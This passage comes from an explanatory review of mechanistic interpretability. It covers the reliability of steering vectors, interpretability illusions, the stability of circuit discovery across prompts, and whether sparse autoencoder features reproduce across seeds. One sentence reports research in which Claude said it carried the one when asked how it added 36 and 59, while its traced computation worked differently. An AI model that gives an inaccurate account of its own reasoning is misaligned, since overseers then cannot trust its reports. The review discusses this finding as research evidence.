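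These results are more compatible than their titles suggest. The last word of a line determines what rhymes with it, so altering the activation there can change the rhyme even if the model has planned nothing. Replacing the newline leaves that word in place, and a model that attends to it late in the next line will still rhyme correctly. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which trained probes on 1,200 generated couplets, found that information about the coming rhyme appears at the newline only as models get larger. Jacopin calls his result a boundary condition rather than a refutation, which seems right because it doesn't contradict the finding about Claude. It does refute the claim that every model able to rhyme stores its plan at the newline.

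### Why an average is not a prevalence

An average over many prompts doesn't reveal how many of them share the effect, as research on steering vectors shows. Researchers make a steering vector by averaging a model's activations on examples of a behaviour, such as agreeing with a certain opinion, and subtracting the average on examples of its opposite. Adding this vector to the model's activations should make the behaviour more likely.

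Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions with two models. For each question, they measured the model's preference for the answer that matched the behaviour. (In technical terms, this is the difference between the two answers' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities.) They repeated the measurement with the vector multiplied by different strengths λ. If prompt i responds in a straight line with slope sᵢ, its preference is

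mᵢ(λ) = mᵢ(0) + λsᵢ,

and the average preference over all prompts rises with slope s̄, the mean of the sᵢ. Tan and colleagues call the slope "steerability". A prompt with a negative slope moves the wrong way, and in several datasets this happened for almost half of the prompts.

Under this equation, the average rises steadily as λ grows, but the share of prompts moving the wrong way stays the same because it depends only on the signs of the slopes. A graph of the average can therefore look reassuring even when many prompts move the wrong way. If the slopes follow a bell curve with mean s̄ and standard deviation σ, the share moving the wrong way is Φ(−s̄/σ), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With an average slope of 0.43σ, a third of the prompts would move the wrong way, yet with enough prompts the average would still be highly statistically significant.

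A follow-up study found a similar share. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) made vectors from seven types of prompt for 36 of these behaviours, using one of the same models. Every type had a positive effect on average, but about one third of all samples moved in the opposite direction, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across individual datasets. The researchers read the logits directly instead of sampling answers, so these are real differences between prompts. However, the count includes movements too small to change the model's answer.

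More recent methods adjust the steering strength to each prompt. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) report in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* that such a method improved results on over 77% of prompts, so more than a fifth may not have improved.

Some of the variation comes from how the answers are labeled. Tan and colleagues found that steering often worked better when the desired answer had a particular label, "A" or "B", even though they had balanced the labels when making the vectors. A forum post, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes a similar case from the indirect-object task. An SAE feature seemed important on average, but it was involved only when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The post recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean.

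It is also possible to choose an average that rewards consistency. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) scores each feature on m different phrasings of the same fact and combines the scores Φ(p) as

((1/m) Σₚ Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

A feature that scores 1 on each of four phrasings has the same ordinary average as one that scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. With ρ = ½, the first feature scores 1 and the second 0.25, while with ρ = 2 the first still scores 1 and the second scores 2. Publishing the scores for both values of ρ would help readers tell a widespread effect from a concentrated one. *Circuit-Diff* also discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings, which reduces noise but removes the kind of disagreement that Tan and colleagues measured.

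### A pattern that belonged to the dataset

Many examples from a single source can also mislead a researcher. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the meaning of individual neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221, several of the top sentences from a set of 164,246 Quora questions were about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about events on particular dates, and in those from novels, characters took out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

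Each pattern was convincing by itself, and neuron 221 was not unusual. The neurons the team examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the activations produced patterns about as often as neurons did, partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

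### Can an explanation predict what happens on nearby prompts?

An explanation of one case usually has consequences for similar ones. If a model makes a coding error because a function's parameter names mislead it, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, an automated process for testing explanations in this way. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI model searches them for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how each one changes how often the behaviour occurs. A separate AI judge rates how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

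The team used the results to test whether interpretability tools help predict the effects of edits. They gave an AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also make five queries to one of three tools that read the model's activations. One tool was an SAE, and the other two describe activations in words. None of the tools improved predictions over reading the transcript alone, across two target models and three families of predicting agent.

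The tools sometimes helped. In the coding example, one tool's output suggested that the model was generating a random integer between "min" and "max", which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases, the output lacked the relevant information or misled the agent. The output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which were generally already in the transcript, but it almost never indicated that one caused the other.

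The agents could only read activations, not change them, and none of their tools was an attribution graph, so this doesn't show that case studies like the Dallas one are uninformative. Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours they studied were simple, and that the tools might do better on more sophisticated ones. But they advise treating causal claims based on such readings as only suggestive, including those in Anthropic's reports on new models. Most case studies in those reports don't compare the readings with what someone could have concluded from the transcript.

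### The case for case studies

Someone has to think of looking for a phenomenon before anyone can count how often it happens. Lindsey and colleagues argue that this is often the hardest step, and that it will become harder as models grow more capable. Many of their results surprised them, although they did not write down their predictions in advance. Once a case study has produced a specific hypothesis, less laborious methods can test it widely. The case study of the rabbit poem led Maar and colleagues to test 1,050 first lines, and Hanna and Ameisen to test 985.

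One case is sometimes enough to answer a question. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in school. This example is enough to refute the assumption that a model's account of its own method is always accurate. One example would also be enough to refute a company's claim that its model never does something dangerous.

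Researchers can also test a case study by intervening, which they couldn't do with a mere correlation, but interventions need controls. Jacopin injected rhyme features at each position in a prompt that stopped just before the rhyme, and in all seven setups the effect was concentrated at the end of the prompt. He then injected random features, and in one Gemma setup all ten had their strongest effect at the same place, each on its own associated word. The location therefore revealed little about where the model chooses its rhyme. The size of the effect was more informative, since the real feature raised the probability of its word to 48%, while none of the random features reached even 0.001%.

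## Does the same circuit appear when the prompts change?

Wang and colleagues worked out the indirect-object circuit by hand, one intervention at a time. Programs can now search for circuits, so researchers can repeat a search with different prompts and compare the results. The circuits often differ a lot, even when the model and the task stay the same. The model may use different procedures for different prompts, but the search may also be noisy, or many different circuits may perform the task equally well.

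### From measured effects to a circuit

Automated searches usually look for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another component's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. The search program uses activation patching to measure how much an edge matters on one prompt, as researchers do for a head. For an edge, though, only the receiving component gets the altered value.

Measuring every edge exactly on 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs of GPT-2 small, at two runs per edge for each prompt, so most methods estimate the effects. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to small changes in that activation. The gradient may change between the two prompts, so a refinement called EAP-IG averages it over several points between them.

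The program then averages each edge's effects over all the prompts and keeps the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value, either all those above a cut-off or a fixed number. Finally, it deletes any edges that no longer lead anywhere.

The averages change gradually as the prompts change, but an edge is either in the circuit or out of it. Suppose the cut-off is 0.10. Three edges have effects of about 0.5, so every search finds them. Another three are near the cut-off, and two different sets of 30 prompts give them these averages:

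| Edge | First set of prompts | Second set of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.110 (in) | 0.090 (out) |
| B | 0.105 (in) | 0.095 (out) |
| C | 0.090 (out) | 0.110 (in) |

The first circuit has five edges and the second has four. They share three of the six edges that appear in either, so their Jaccard index (overlap divided by union) is only 0.5, even though no average changed by more than 0.02.

Shifts of this size are normal. If an edge's effect has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts, its average over 30 prompts has a standard error of 0.05/√30 ≈ 0.009. Using more prompts would reduce this error, but among tens of thousands of edges, a few will probably still be so close to the cut-off that a new sample of prompts could change whether they are included. Losing one edge can also disconnect others, which makes the circuits differ even more.

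### Repeating the search with resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta. They used three tasks, including the indirect-object task. In the agreement task, the model has to choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun. In the greater-than task, it should complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1352 to the year 13" with a later year.

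For GPT-2 small, the researchers were able to compute exact effects on two of the tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean, as in the example above. EAP added more noise, and the standard deviation of its estimates was often larger than their mean.

They then drew 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset and ran an EAP-IG search on each. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56, which means two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Two random sets of 200 edges in GPT-2 small would have an index of about 0.003, so the searches find some real structure. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts instead, the average index was 0.80.

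| Task | Model | Resampled prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | not tested |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | not tested |
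| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | not tested |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of the eight combinations in the table, only GPT-2 small on agreement meets this threshold, and every resample there gave the same circuit.

Using one threshold for all circuits penalizes small ones. If one edge in a seven-edge circuit is replaced, the index falls to 6/8 = 0.75. The indirect-object circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 12 edges, depending on the search settings. Those from the resampled data also disagreed with the full model's answer on 69% of prompts. A search that fails to find a working circuit is likely to return different edges each time, so the low figures for Llama may reflect the search more than the model.

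Better estimates can remove some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, introduce a method called CEAP. Like EAP-IG, it divides the path between the two prompts into K steps. Let aₖ be the activation at the start of step k, counting from 0, and gₖ the gradient there. The two methods then score the activation as follows:

EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) × (1/K) Σₖ gₖ

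CEAP: Σₖ gₖ × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

In a two-step example, the gradient is 10 in the first step and 0 in the second, while the activation stays at 0 during the first step and rises to 1 during the second. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation and gets 5. CEAP multiplies the gradient by the change in activation at each step and adds the results, which gives 10 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. CEAP is right, because the activation changed only when the score did not depend on it.

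Wu and colleagues compared the methods on four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and used each sample to search for circuits, one template at a time. The circuits that CEAP found overlapped at least about as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

### Do different templates have different circuits?

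Wu and colleagues also used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits for prompts in the same group overlapped substantially, but those from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M. Because a task can have an unlimited number of templates, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a whole task.

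They also tried training for sparsity, which forces most of a model's weights to zero, as a remedy. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The increased overlap between templates is therefore weak evidence that the models had merged their different procedures for the same task.

This seems to conflict with the average of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of the work by Méloux and colleagues as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically. Much of the disagreement probably arises because Méloux and colleagues compare circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compare circuits for single prompts.

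A search that averages over prompts can return the same circuit for every dataset even if that circuit combines two mechanisms the model never uses together. Suppose half the prompts in every dataset follow a template on which only edge 1 matters, and the other half follow a template on which only edge 2 matters. The circuits for two prompts from different templates share no edges, so their Jaccard index is 0. But averaged over any of the datasets, each edge has half of its full effect. If that is above the cut-off, every search returns the same circuit containing both edges, and the Jaccard index between the circuits for any two datasets is 1.

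The papers also vary the wording by different amounts. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts because they considered them too simple. Wu and colleagues used 15 kinds of agreement prompt with different grammar, including "The author" and "The author next to the guards". In the short prompt, the noun is the last word before the verb, so the information about whether it is singular is already available at that position. In the longer one, attention heads have to move that information from an earlier word. Wu and colleagues interpret separate circuits as redundant algorithms for a single task, but even a model with no redundancy may need different edges for these two prompts.

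*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on models that grade text, supports the idea that the amount of rewording matters. When researchers reworded the grading instruction for Qwen2.5-7B, the new circuit for one task overlapped 75% with the old one. Circuits from two halves of the original data overlapped by only 65–70%, so the rewording had no more effect than a new sample of data. When the researchers also renamed the prompt's field labels, the overlap in one set of comparisons was 39–56%.

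Oddly, paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did. On the five combinations with both figures, the average is 0.80 for paraphrasing and 0.43 for resampling. The resampled circuits were also worse. On the indirect-object task, the outputs of the Llama-3.2-1B circuits differed from the model's on 66% of prompts after resampling, but on only 16% after paraphrasing. Resampling the same prompts should not make circuits so much worse, so the two sets of searches may have differed in some other way. These figures are therefore not good evidence that circuits are more robust to wording than to sampling.

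### The indirect-object circuit on other inputs

Another way to test a circuit is to keep it fixed and change the prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) does this with the indirect-object circuit. In the usual description, the circuit suppresses the name that occurs twice and outputs the other. It should therefore fail when both names occur twice, for example when "Mary was happy" comes after Mary and John go to the store and before John gives someone a drink. But GPT-2 small still rates "Mary" as more likely than "John" about 89% of the time.

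The researchers measured how strongly the circuit and the full model favoured the right name, using the difference between the two names' logits. The circuit's faithfulness is its logit difference divided by the model's, which should ideally be 1. It was 0.90 on 200 ordinary prompts, but rose to 1.29 when "Mary" occurred twice and 2.59 when it occurred three times. On the prompts that repeated "Mary", the circuit therefore favoured the right name more strongly than the model it was meant to explain.

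The test caused this result by disabling every path outside the circuit. The original prompts repeat only John's name, so the circuit includes the path that detects this repetition but not the path that would detect a repetition of Mary's. On the new prompts, the full model detects both repetitions and becomes less certain. With the path for Mary disabled, the isolated circuit can suppress only "John", which happens to be the right name to suppress.

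Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts. The circuits they found contained every component of the original, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85%, and the added edges came from the extra words. The list of components therefore generalized well, but the simple description of what they do did not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also cites work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showing that the original circuit can fail systematically on ordinary inputs.

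Some failures on individual prompts are less serious than they look. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as |1 − Q_circuit/Q_model|, where Q is the change in the score between the altered prompt and the original. If Q is 2.0 for the model and 1.8 for the circuit, the two differ by 0.2 and unfaithfulness is 0.1. If Q is 0.01 for the model and 0.21 for the circuit, they still differ by 0.2, but unfaithfulness is 20. On one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one.

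Extreme scores tended to occur on prompts where the model's effect was close to zero. The actual gap between circuit and model was usually smaller on those prompts, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the extreme scores are largely an artefact of dividing by a number close to zero. This does not explain the score of 2.59 that Nainani and colleagues found, because the model's average logit difference in that case was 1.23.

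The same component may have a different function in different circuits. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters based on the order of the names, and other differences in wording had no clear effect. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more clusters, which corresponded to differences in wording.

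Both clusters in GPT-2 small include the same attention head, which copies the answer, but it receives different signals in each. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the signal marks Kelly as the second item in a pair. When the answer comes first in the pair, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The difference between the signals was measured directly, but a language model wrote these descriptions of them, which Franco and colleagues consider suggestive.

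### Can different edges do the same job?

None of these comparisons shows whether two circuits with different edges are different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by running circuits on prompts other than those used to find them. In their main task, the model reads a list of unrelated words in which a sequence occurs twice, as in "A B C D … A B C", and has to continue with "D". They kept the task the same but varied the words, using four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and a mixture weighted by how often each word occurs in the training text.

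They generated three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions and searched for a circuit for each set in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. Their method, ACDC, tries removing each edge in turn and leaves it out if the model's output changes by less than a threshold.

The circuits had quite different edges. Two circuits from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard index of 0.80 in the smallest model but only 0.39 in the largest. For circuits from different bands, the averages were only slightly lower, at 0.76 and 0.37, so most of the variation appeared even between circuits for the same kind of words.

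The circuits nevertheless performed similarly. A circuit tested on another set of prompts from its own band kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy. Some edges appeared in the circuits for only one band. Adding these to the edges common to all conditions raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. If the edges performed a computation needed only for, say, rare words, they should not have helped so much with common ones.

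On their own, edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters.

Redundancy could explain this pattern. Suppose two paths carry the same information, and either is enough for the task. ACDC can remove one without much effect, but then it has to keep the other. Slightly different prompts may change which path ACDC removes, even though the model computes the same thing. The circuits found with either path would then both be valid.

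A circuit is non-identifiable if no amount of data could single it out as the one correct circuit. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and others listed every possible circuit in small networks trained on logical functions and found many that made no errors. Méloux and colleagues point out that instability alone does not prove non-identifiability, because some of it could disappear with more data or better estimates. The transfer results are stronger evidence of non-identifiability because they show that circuits with different edges can perform equally well.

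But the circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for the two lower-frequency bands scored 92% on higher-frequency words, while circuits for the higher-frequency bands scored 72% on lower-frequency words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the low-frequency circuits being larger, as measured by their number of edges. The asymmetry mostly reversed when they repeated the study with an agreement task, where low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger. Circuits for that task also transferred well between bands.

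The tests found no separate mechanisms, so the researchers needed to check that the tests could detect them where they exist. As a positive control, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying, and disabling MLPs damaged only the lookup, so the rules relied on different components.

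In those six models, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, while circuits for different rules averaged 0.21. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore distinguish mechanisms that differ this clearly. The control does not show that they could distinguish mechanisms that overlap heavily, as those in a real language model might.

The study could also have missed small effects. Depending on the model, it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Adding the band-specific edges helped 1.6 to 2.9 points more on their own band, a statistically significant difference in all five models. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers disabled edges in other ways, but some of these methods reduced the larger models'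 accuracy almost to zero, which makes a small difference hard to detect. The circuits could still be slightly specialized for word frequency.

In another test, which did not depend on the circuits, the researchers inserted the activation from the end of one prompt into another prompt from a different band. In the four larger models, this produced the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. These figures come from layers near the end of the network, where the model may already have computed the answer, so they are weaker evidence that the earlier steps are the same.

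### Unstable edges and stable computations

The exact list of edges in a circuit can change with a new sample of similar prompts, and a single search doesn't show which edges would appear again. Coarser descriptions tend to change less. *CircuitSteer* (2026) resampled its examples for Gemma-2-2B and found Jaccard indices of 0.58 to 0.77 for the edges. The steering vectors it built by combining each circuit's features had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97 across samples, where 1 means the same direction. This was a small test that compared only two samples.

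A coarser description can also hide differences. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, including connections that the search excluded, which makes an incomplete circuit look almost complete. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions this way, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only those edges.

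The computation may be stable, at least when only the vocabulary changes. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly varied the words. In one test on Pythia-160M, they also removed the ten unrelated words before the repeated sequence, and circuits for the long and short prompts kept 96% to 97% of their accuracy on the other kind. This change is small compared with the differences in grammar between the agreement templates, so the result does not rule out that the circuits Wu and colleagues found for different templates are separate mechanisms. Finding out would require systematically testing each circuit on the other templates. One example from Wu and colleagues suggests that some of the circuits are not interchangeable. When they used a circuit from one agreement prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, it moved towards singular verbs instead. Choices of method can matter even more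 than prompts. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found that thousands of defensible combinations of settings for the indirect-object task produced circuits with a median overlap of 4% and functional agreement barely above chance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches on fresh prompts, keeping the edges that most of them find, and testing each circuit under every condition before concluding that the mechanisms differ. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead aims to guarantee that a circuit will stay the same if the set of examples changes by no more than a stated amount. Repeated searches take a lot of compute. The 75 circuits for the copying task took about 736 GPU-hours, although the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

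## Do sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds find the same features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same language model and text can learn different features. To measure how much the features differ, researchers train several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds and compare the results.

### What an SAE computes

Let x be an activation. An SAE with m features computes

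f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The first line is the encoder. It gives each feature i a number fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is inactive and positive when it is active. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b_dec,

where dᵢ is the i-th column of W_dec. Each feature therefore has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines when it is active, and its decoder vector dᵢ is the direction it adds to the sum.

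In the original design, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, called an L1 penalty, keeps most features inactive, and λ sets the balance between the two. Training could lower the L1 penalty just by making every fᵢ smaller and every dᵢ longer, so researchers usually fix the length of each dᵢ at 1. A newer design, TopK, replaces the penalty by keeping the k largest values of f for each activation and setting the rest to zero.

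Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would uncover the features a model really uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of features that cannot be divided further. With a complete list, researchers might be able to check a claim such as "this model will never lie" by going through the features one by one.

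If SAEs did produce this list, two runs with different seeds should produce the same one. Agreement would not prove the list is right, since both runs could share a bias from the method or the text. But if the runs disagree, at least one list is incomplete or wrong.

A model may have a true list of features even if SAEs trained with different seeds find different features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions and prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs recover more of these directions as they get larger, starting with the most common. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a counterpart in each of five larger SAEs.

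### Matching two dictionaries

The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary. Shuffling them, while keeping each encoder vector paired with its decoder vector, would not change what the SAE computes. Feature 1 in one run therefore has no particular connection to feature 1 in another, and researchers have to match the features before they can compare them.

They usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose two runs, A and B, each produce three features, and their decoder vectors have these cosine similarities:

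| | B1: years | B2: French text | B3: semicolons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: French text | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| A2: French verbs | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| A3: years | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Comparing features with the same number gives 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, an average of 0.33, which wrongly suggests that the runs have little in common.

Maximum cosine similarity pairs each feature in A with the most similar one in B. A1 and A2 both pair with B2, and A3 pairs with B1. The three similarities average 0.88, and all are above 0.7, a common cut-off for calling two features the same.

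The Hungarian algorithm allows each feature only one partner and finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. It pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1. The average falls to 0.72, and only two of the three pairs pass the cut-off. The first method hid the fact that the feature for French verbs has no real counterpart in B.

A stricter rule also compares the encoder vectors. If the encoder vectors of A3 and B1 had a similarity of only 0.6, the two features would point in the same direction but be active on somewhat different texts. Only A1 would then count as shared. The overlap between the same two dictionaries could therefore be 100%, 67% or 33%, depending on the rule.

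In real dictionaries, the choice between the two matching methods makes little difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods' sets of matched features had a Jaccard index of 0.978. Including the encoder in the matching rule can matter much more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits with three seeds. In one setting, 48% of features had a counterpart by decoder similarity alone, but under 2% did when the rule also included the encoder.

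### Changing only the seed

The best-known test is from Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the starting weights differed.

They ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met this standard. The similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor ones, so the result does not depend entirely on the cut-off. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features.

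With tens of thousands of features, the sampling error in comparing two runs is tiny, but two runs can't show how much the overlap varies between seeds. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for nine in total. On average, about 35% of the features in one run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in another run, about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. The actual proportion is far higher, so some features must reappear in most runs while others hardly ever do. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated each feature's chance of reappearing from 96 runs on GPT-2 and found the same kind of split.

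Training more SAEs and pooling their features would find some of the missing ones, but with diminishing returns. The proportion of features found in only one run fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If that pattern continued, every new run would add features that no earlier run had found, though nine runs are not many for such a prediction.

### Unshared features can still make sense

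Some of the unshared features have clear meanings, so they are not all noise. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then scored how well the explanation distinguished 100 texts that activated the feature from 100 that did not. Features that appeared in more runs had better scores on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored highly.

One feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The algorithm paired it with a feature from the other run that had a similarity of only 0.10 and an explanation about characters inside longer words. The researchers picked examples like this for the contrast between a good explanation in one run and a poor one in the other, so they show that an interpretable feature can lack a close match in another run, but not how often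 this happens.

A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that a feature would appear again with a different seed. If a researcher finds no feature for negation, for example, in one SAE, another seed might have produced one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of what the model uses.

Features with high decoder similarity, by contrast, usually do have the same meaning. In a position paper, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the explanations of matched features were. Pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features matched across seeds were active on largely the same tokens, with a median activation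 correlation of 0.90 in two of their settings.

### What changes the overlap

Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds share a smaller percentage of their features when their dictionaries are larger. The number of shared features can still rise. For example, if the overlap fell from 80% with 4,096 features to 50% with 32,768, the number shared would rise from about 3,300 to about 16,400.

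Allowing more features to be active at once also lowers the overlap, and longer training raises it. Lim and colleagues confirmed both effects with three seeds on Pythia-70M, using TopK SAEs with 8,192 features. They counted a feature as stable if it had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in both other runs. After a billion training tokens, 64% of features were stable when k, the number of features active at once, was 64. This fell to 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, most features never became active, and only about 16% of those that did were stable.

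Among features that matched in both or neither of the other two runs, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens of training and 76% after a billion, with k = 64. If training stops early, an SAE may therefore look much more dependent on its seed than it would have after more training.

The evidence on architecture conflicts. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even when about the same number of features were active. Song and colleagues compared seven designs on Pythia-160M and found TopK and a close relative, BatchTopK, the most consistent. They measured consistency by the average similarity after Hungarian matching,

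(1/m) Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|,

where aᵢ is a decoder vector from one run and b_π(i) is its partner from the other. TopK scored about 0.80.

This is an average similarity, so it does not mean that 80% of the features matched. If three quarters of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest 0.2, the average would also be 0.80. Song and colleagues also tuned each design for consistency, choosing the settings with the highest score across three runs. Their result is good evidence of what careful tuning can achieve, but a typical SAE downloaded or trained for another purpose may be less consistent. The two studies used different models and tuned their SAEs differently, so either ranking of the designs may not hold generally.

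### Why earlier studies found more agreement

Before 2025, SAEs seemed fairly stable. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that ordinary ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small learned similar features with different seeds, although SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output, with no reconstruction term, differed a lot. The seed also changed which texts the SAE was trained on, so the test was harder in this respect than the one on Pythia. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of features had a counterpart.

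| Study | Model | SAE | Rule for a match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | ReLU, 768 to 98,304 features | Decoder only | 94% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | TopK, 8,192 features, k = 64 | Decoder only, in two other runs | 64% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | TopK, 32,768 features | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 features | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
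| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | TopK, 16,384 features | Encoder and decoder | Under 2% |

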